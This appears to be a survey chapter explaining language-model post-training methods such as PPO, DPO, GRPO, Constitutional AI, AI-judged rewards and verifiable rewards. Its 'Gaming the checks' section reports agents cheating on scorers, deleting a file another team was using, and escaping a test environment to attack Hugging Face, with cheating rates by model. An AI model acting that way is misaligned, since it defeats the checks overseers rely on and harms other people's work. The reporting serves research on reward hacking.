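Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics* that PPO usually keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value function. If each has 7 billion parameters and each parameter takes two bytes, they fill 56 gigabytes before training starts. During training, the policy and the value function need several times more memory, because the algorithm also stores gradients and running averages for their parameters.

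The policy also has to write new answers throughout training, one token at a time, whereas supervised training processes all the tokens of an existing text at once. Every method that trains on fresh samples needs this extra computation, and longer answers need more of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained to reason in answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, a step of reinforcement learning took about 1,000 seconds, of which updating the model took only 125. Generating answers took about 5 times as much computing as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

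PPO's results also depend heavily on its settings. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 34-billion-parameter model that could solve 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 samples lowered the score to 18.0%. The score reached 44.4% when the researchers rescaled the advantages, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy.

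### Direct preference optimisation

Standard RLHF trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses it to train the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for an answer's reward gives β log *Z* plus β times the answer's log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model.

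The term *Z* is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the usual loss for comparisons and replaced the best policy with the policy in training. If ℓ(*y*) is the log-ratio of answer *y*, the loss for a chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* is:

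$$\ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\bigr), \qquad L = -\log\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1. The margin *m* is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. This implies a 57% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, so the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69.

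Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's scaling factor is β times the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, here 0.1 × 0.43. If the two changes in log-probability were swapped, the factor would be 0.1 × 0.57, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

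The coefficient β still controls how far the policy moves. Predicting a choice with 90% confidence requires the two changes in log-probability to differ by 22 if β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 if β is 0.5.

DPO needs no reward model, value function or sampling during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These advantages made it popular with groups that could not easily run PPO.

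### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 4, the margin is again 0.3 and the loss is again 0.55. Yet the chosen answer is now only 37% as likely as it was, and other answers must have become more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses become more likely when DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. In other cases the change was harmless, as when a model trained to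 prefer "Yes" to "No" shifted from "Yes" to "yes".

Their explanation is that a model computes logits by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token, so training on this pair moves the internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning. The remaining direction may be closer to "Yes" than to either of them.

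The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen answers.

PPO can also raise the probability of unwanted answers, but it then samples them, so the reward model and the KL penalty can push them back down. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset. In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, the reference model writes answers A and B equally often and never writes C, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C the other 90% has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never writes B. Under PPO's objective, the KL penalty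 for writing C would be infinite. With enough comparisons of every possible answer, DPO would have the same best policy as RLHF with a KL penalty, but real datasets cover only a tiny share of the possible answers.

### Training on the best samples

Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to choose among its answers. If 10% of a model's answers are excellent and the reward model reliably scores those highest, the best of 16 samples is excellent 81% of the time, but the model has to generate 16 answers for each one it returns.

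Rejection sampling, which Meta used for the first four rounds of Llama 2, moves this computation into training by fine-tuning the model on the best answers. Developers can generate and score all the samples before they start an update, and they need no new software for the update.

However, the model learns nothing from the rejected answers, and it is trained to imitate the best answer even when the whole set is bad. Ahmadian and colleagues tested a repeated version called RAFT and found that adding random noise to the reward hurt it more than it hurt a form of REINFORCE that used all the samples. A noisy score can rank the wrong answer first, and RAFT then trains on that answer alone.

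### A return to simpler policy gradients

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the unstable updates PPO is designed to prevent are rare in RLHF. PPO's value function and clipped update are meant for a policy that starts from random behaviour, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results. PPO also achieved the highest reward when its advantages relied least on the value function's predictions.

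They therefore went back to REINFORCE and treated each answer as a single action. Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples *k* answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

An answer's own reward must stay out of its baseline, or the average update would no longer match the true gradient.

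In the same month, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a similar method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to avoid training a value function as large as the policy. A reward model usually scores only the complete answer, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

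$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Suppose a model writes four answers with rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.24:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 | −1.34 |
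| B | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 4 | 2.67 | +1.33 | +0.45 |
| D | 6 | 2.00 | +4.00 | +1.34 |

Before the division, GRPO's advantages are three quarters the size of the leave-one-out ones, so the main difference is the division. Rewards of 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 would produce the same GRPO advantages, although the answers are nearly equal in quality. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards hardly vary.

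Both methods suit reward models trained on comparisons, because subtracting an average for each prompt removes any constant difference in scores between prompts.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. The paper used 64 samples per question, compared with the two or four that Ahmadian and colleagues used.

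Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's assistant data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to the dataset's reference answers.

| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Anthropic dialogues (Pythia 6.9B) | Anthropic dialogues (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
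| REINFORCE with average reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO's low score on the last task should be interpreted cautiously. Its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for leave-one-out and 104 for DPO, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about PPO. They used the same Anthropic data and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The two studies used different starting models and different versions of PPO, and PPO's sensitivity to its settings could explain much of the disagreement.

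Xu's group also tested repeated DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the new pairs. The helpfulness score below is relative to an existing model.

| Measure | Before | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
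| Programming contest problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After DPO, the programming model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO had an advantage because it learned from test results on the model's own programs, whereas plain DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. But on another set of programming problems, repeated DPO did worse than supervised training alone, even though it used tests to label the model's own programs.

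A broader study found a much smaller gap. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five datasets, using the same preference comparisons for both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

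The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With DPO, the average score was 54.7 after training on Chatbot Arena votes and 61.0 after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers and ratings from language models. Using PPO instead raised the UltraFeedback score to 62.2. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook, Lambert, who worked on the study, calls data the largest factor in whether the process succeeds.

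A better reward model also helped PPO less than one might expect. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. But the average score after PPO rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, though accuracy on grade-school mathematics improved by 5 points.

### Fresh samples and fixed data

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their training answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates these differences by training two sets of models with the same loss on different answers. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. One set of models trained on a fixed dataset of comparisons. The other trained on pairs of answers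 that the current policy had just written, labeled by a preference model fitted to the same dataset.

Fresh samples gave better results at the same KL divergence and a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. A separate "gold" preference model scored quality, much as in Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation, so the experiment did not test whether people would agree.

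The result is surprising because both sets of models ultimately learned from the same comparisons. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including the size of the policy and the variety and quality of the fixed answers, and none accounted for the gap. Models trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers was preferred, but worse at writing good answers. Fixed data worked better when the answers came from a model close to the starting policy.

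Ziegler's group and Anthropic had also found that fresh answers help, but people supplied new judgments in their experiments. Tang's experiment suggests that fresh answers help even when only a model supplies new judgments.

### Preference training in recent models

Olmo 3 is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The DPO data for its reasoning version are 200,000 pairs of answers, in which the chosen answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a person or a judge model compare the two.

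Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on only the chosen answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. The model no longer improved by imitating the chosen answers, but it could still learn from how they differed from much worse ones. In another test, reinforcement learning raised the score from 70.1 to 71.9 without DPO and to 74.1 with it, though each result comes from a single run.

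The version for ordinary chat also trained on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. At first these pairs did not help, apparently because most of the answers were similarly good. The researchers then included answers from weak models in each set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. On a chat test that corrects for length, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42.2 to 69.7. Reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 59.8 but greatly improved the model's mathematics.

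*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this recipe has a side effect. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often as before, and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs from the large and small models.

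The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train Instella-MoE on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. DPO at first lowered its benchmark accuracy, but did not lower that of a conventional model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

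The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to match human preferences as well as to improve benchmark scores. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November 2026 talk, Lambert explains that the specialist models behind DeepSeek V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra are still trained with older recipes. These specialists then act as teachers while each final model trains on its own samples.

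## Rewards from AI judges and from checkable answers

In December 2022, Anthropic began using a language model to choose between answers, with a method it named Constitutional AI. No person chose between the answers in the preference data for Olmo 3, a later model. Since 2022, developers have also moved much of their reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the answer without a judge.

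### Critique and revision

Training on human labels for harmlessness had made Anthropic's early assistant dodge sensitive questions. The labels were also opaque, because nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and work out their combined effect. *Constitutional AI* replaced these labels with short written principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning:

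1. A model trained with RLHF only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in that light.
3. The model rewrites the answer.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. Its critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advises against the idea.

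The researchers ran this procedure on 182,831 prompts. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

A reward model fitted to human judgments scored each revision as less harmful than the one before, but also as less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and a large model revised its answers about as well without writing a critique first. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible, though a critique that hardly affects the revision is weak evidence of why the model changed its answer.

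### Comparisons made by a model

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives a principle and both answers, labeled A and B, and chooses one. Under one principle, it chooses the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The researchers did not just record the choice. They used the probability *q* that the feedback model gave to option A as a target for the reward model. If *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better, the loss is:

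$$L = -q \log P - (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

This loss is lowest when *P* equals *q*, which happens when the score gap is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A probability of 60% gives a gap of 0.41, and 99% gives 4.6. Training on these probabilities worked much better than treating every choice as certain.

The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it answered. The reasoning usually settled on one option, so the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

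The reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The helpful model that wrote the revisions had also been trained on human comparisons.

Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. It almost never evaded a question, and usually explained its objections instead. But the test favoured the new method, because the researchers had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The workers who labelled data for the older models had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI labels and how much from a clearer statement of what Anthropic wanted. Written principles do have a practical advantage,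 since developers can change them without paying people to label everything again.

AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation. After too much training, the assistant became harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help. They had chosen the principles informally and thought a wider group should write them in future.

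### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of labels on the same tasks. At Google, they took OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, which already had human labels, and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the pairs again. They fitted separate reward models to the human and AI labels, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 policy with a form of REINFORCE. People judged the results:

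| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI labels on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and direct comparisons between the policies trained on them were also close to even. AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

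Model judges have their own biases. The order of the two answers influenced the PaLM 2 models, especially the smaller ones, so the researchers had the model judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its label is 55%. Averaging corrects for order but not for other biases, such as a bias toward certain phrases, and the policy can learn these. Several summaries from the policy trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post hadn't asked that. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar bias toward requests for advice in a reward model trained on human labels.

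With the best prompts, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the original summary project. But they tested the model only on pairs where the human labeler was confident. On easy pairs, the best labelers in the original project agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time, so the model may have been a worse judge than a good labeler.

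A less accurate judge was still useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet people preferred summaries from a policy trained on its labels to those from the starting model 68% of the time. One plausible reason is that many of the judge's mistakes were random, and random mistakes do not reverse the ranking of summaries.

### From a single score to a rubric

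Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model and asking a language model to rate each new answer from 1 to 10. They took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability *P*(*i*) that the judge gave to each:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 4, the score is 7.0. The researchers rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1 before using them as rewards.

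People preferred summaries from a policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same judge's comparisons. Unlike a frozen reward model, a judge that reads each new answer does not go out of date as the policy changes, but a language model has to grade every sample. In the helpfulness test, the judge was the same model as the starting policy. People preferred the trained version's replies to the original's 66% of the time, so the model could evidently recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

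A rating from 1 to 10 leaves it to the judge to decide what matters. A rubric sets this out in advance as a list of criteria, which can be different for every prompt. In a simple version, criterion *j* has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and the judge sets *c<sub>j</sub>* to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available points:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

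Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The rubric might give five points for telling the user to seek urgent care, three for asking about other symptoms and two for not naming a drug dose. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns seven of the ten points, for a reward of 0.7.

Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without checkable answers. In his November 2026 talk, he said that training in these subjects now relies heavily on language models as graders. The professionals whom AI companies pay to write rubric criteria therefore still shape the reward, although they may never see the answers being graded.

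DeepMind had also divided good behaviour into separate rules for Sparrow, but people judged whether a reply broke them. With a rubric, a model usually makes that judgment, so its biases still affect the result. The policy can also learn to mention everything in the rubric without giving a clear answer, unless clarity is one of the criteria.

### What Tülu 3 checked

If a question has a known answer, a short program can replace the judge. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used such checks in the last stage of an otherwise familiar recipe. They started with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and trained them in three stages:

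1. Supervised fine-tuning used about 939,000 prompts on subjects from mathematics and programming to safety.
2. DPO used a set of 354,192 comparisons, which included answers from the fine-tuned Tülu model and from other models. The researchers generated this preference data synthetically.
3. Reinforcement learning used mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. A correct answer earned a fixed reward and any other answer earned nothing.

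The table shows scores after each stage for the smallest and largest models. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. IFEval tests whether models follow checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 tests chat.

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 405B, SFT | 405B, DPO | 405B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
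| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Preference training accounted for most of the average improvement after SFT and nearly all of the improvement in chat. Verifiable rewards added only 0.4 points to the smallest model's average and nothing to the 70-billion-parameter model's. They helped the largest model most on MATH, where DPO had lowered its score.

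The training tasks also closely resembled the tests. The researchers drew mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH collections and types of checkable instruction from IFEval. Gains on those three tests are therefore weak evidence that the model became better at reasoning in general.

Checks can also produce comparisons. In *Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of asking for a poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with "g". Developers can ask a model for the poem with and without that condition, then mark the version that meets it as the chosen answer. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. DPO can then train a model on these pairs without anyone having expressed a preference.

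### DeepSeek-R1 and the need for a good start

Tülu 3 used verifiable rewards as a finishing step. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave reinforcement learning a much larger role in R1, a reasoning model it released two months later, in January 2025. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, sets out the order of its training. DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning, and used it to seed reasoning behaviour for the main run. R1 itself then went through four stages:

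1. supervised training on examples of reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks;
3. supervised fine-tuning on selected samples of the model's own answers;
4. a final round of reinforcement learning.

The examples of reasoning matter because a right-or-wrong reward carries no information if every sampled answer gets the same result. GRPO compares answers with their group's average, so all its advantages are then zero. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *k* answers includes both successes and failures is:

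$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

When a model gives eight answers to a problem, the chance that they include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, 57% if it succeeds 10% of the time and 8% if it succeeds 1% of the time. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can teach it to do so reliably.

Developers therefore now add worked reasoning to the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning, a step Lambert considers crucial. He says it is unclear whether any laboratory still has a pretrained model with almost no ability to reason step by step. So an experiment that starts from a current "base" model may partly draw out behaviour the model had already learned from examples.

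### Many specialists, one final model

By 2026, several developers had split post-training by subject. According to Lambert, Xiaomi introduced the method, and the latest GPT models also use it. Developers first give one model a general foundation through supervised training. They then train several copies of it, each as a specialist in one subject. Finally, they use the specialists to train a single model, called the student.

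This last step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. In the usual form, as in GLM-5's last stage, the signal for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.4. Every token therefore gets its own signal, whereas checking the final answer gives only one number for a reply that may be thousands of tokens long.

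With this arrangement, developers also don't have to balance every reward in a single training run. They can train a mathematics specialist on checked answers and another model on preferences. Any human comparisons then affect the final model indirectly, through the probabilities of a teacher trained on them.

### The growth in computing

Reinforcement learning used to be cheap compared with pretraining. For InstructGPT, PPO took about 1.6% as much computing. Lambert compares the processor time for three recent models:

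| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

The American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, on 16 October, according to FutureSearch. Beam's figures are calculated from the number of processors and the length of each run. Pretraining used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, and reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 for four weeks. Turing Post notes that Reflection has not released its complete pretraining data or training pipeline. The ratio for Inkling is less certain because its developer, Thinking Machines, disclosed how long pretraining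 took but not how many processors it used.

GPU-hours also overstate the amount of computation in reinforcement learning. The model spends much of that time generating answers, which uses the processors less fully than pretraining does, so the ratios would be lower if measured in arithmetic operations.

The available figures for the largest American companies are estimates by outsiders. Lambert reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis covering the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI from early 2024 to late 2026. Pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for later quarters are estimates. In a separate article, SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone.

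The growth is partly due to longer tasks. In 2020, a summariser wrote a few dozen words before being scored. Lambert shows data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts in one day of a training run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 7 minutes for mathematics and science. For software engineering, where the model edits files and runs commands, it took 93 minutes and 249 turns. The number of attempts has also grown, to more than 100 million for Beam.

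### What people still supply

Lambert argues that preference data is hard to replace because nobody can write a formula for what people want from an open-ended answer. Developers still use it to adjust qualities such as clarity, helpfulness and safety, where the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative.

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent public collections of human preferences made for a model are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Researchers can therefore study how human labels affected models such as Llama 2, but they cannot tell how much such labels contributed to the leading chatbots of 2026.

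The expense of human comparisons helps explain why smaller groups use AI feedback. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. In his example, the supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer throws out more of the early batches because the instructions still need work. The comparisons should cover answers from the buyer's current model, so delays can make them out of date. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

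Developers now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks that are difficult for current models. Lee and colleagues recommended treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, because a policy can amplify the biases of an AI judge. Their tests of AI labels covered only summaries and everyday conversation.

### Gaming the checks

A verifiable reward is exact only about what it checks. Comparing a model's answer with a known answer does not detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Software tests miss any cases their writer left out, as happened with the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

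Suppose honest attempts at a task pass the check 20% of the time, while a trick passes every time. With a baseline of 0.2, honest attempts have an average advantage of zero and the trick has an advantage of 0.8. Training therefore makes the trick more likely whenever the model tries it, and the model is more likely to find such a trick if it makes more attempts.

Agents that can edit files and use a network have more ways to cheat, such as changing the program that scores them or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face,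 a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often agents from different developers cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports from the same test:

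| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models means little. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

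These rates measure how often finished models cheat, but do not explain why. A model may cheat because training rewarded it for exploiting checks, or because it never learned which actions were off limits. A low rate could result from better checks, later training against cheating, or both. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is not enough to predict the rate. All these models probably had extensive reinforcement learning. If so, the lowest rates show that such training does not always produce a model that cheats often.

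Experiments in which researchers control the training are better evidence about causes. Faisal reports that Anthropic published one in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested finished models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates across 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. The tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so these rates cannot show whether newer models have improved. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were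 not more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed training and alignment techniques. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they said that doing so was wrong less than half the time.

Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. AISI warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. In training, too, a successful trick can raise the reward just as a real improvement would. One safeguard is to have another system monitor the reasoning that a model writes while it works. Lambert notes that after the July incident, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

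## Why safety researchers developed the method, and the dispute over its effects

Researchers worried about programs that cheat on their rewards long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might disable its vision. A better reward would also have to make the robot throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost phone, and no list of such exceptions would be complete. A person could check only some of the robot's decisions, a problem Amodei and colleagues named scalable oversight. A year later, co-author Paul Christiano led the first work on deep learning from human comparisons, and co-author John Schulman led the first work on PPO.

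### Goals that nobody can write down

Christiano's team gave much the same reason for its 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots. A reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is hard to write, and a rough one may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The team hoped that learning from comparisons would extend reinforcement learning to such tasks and help people communicate their real objectives to AI systems.

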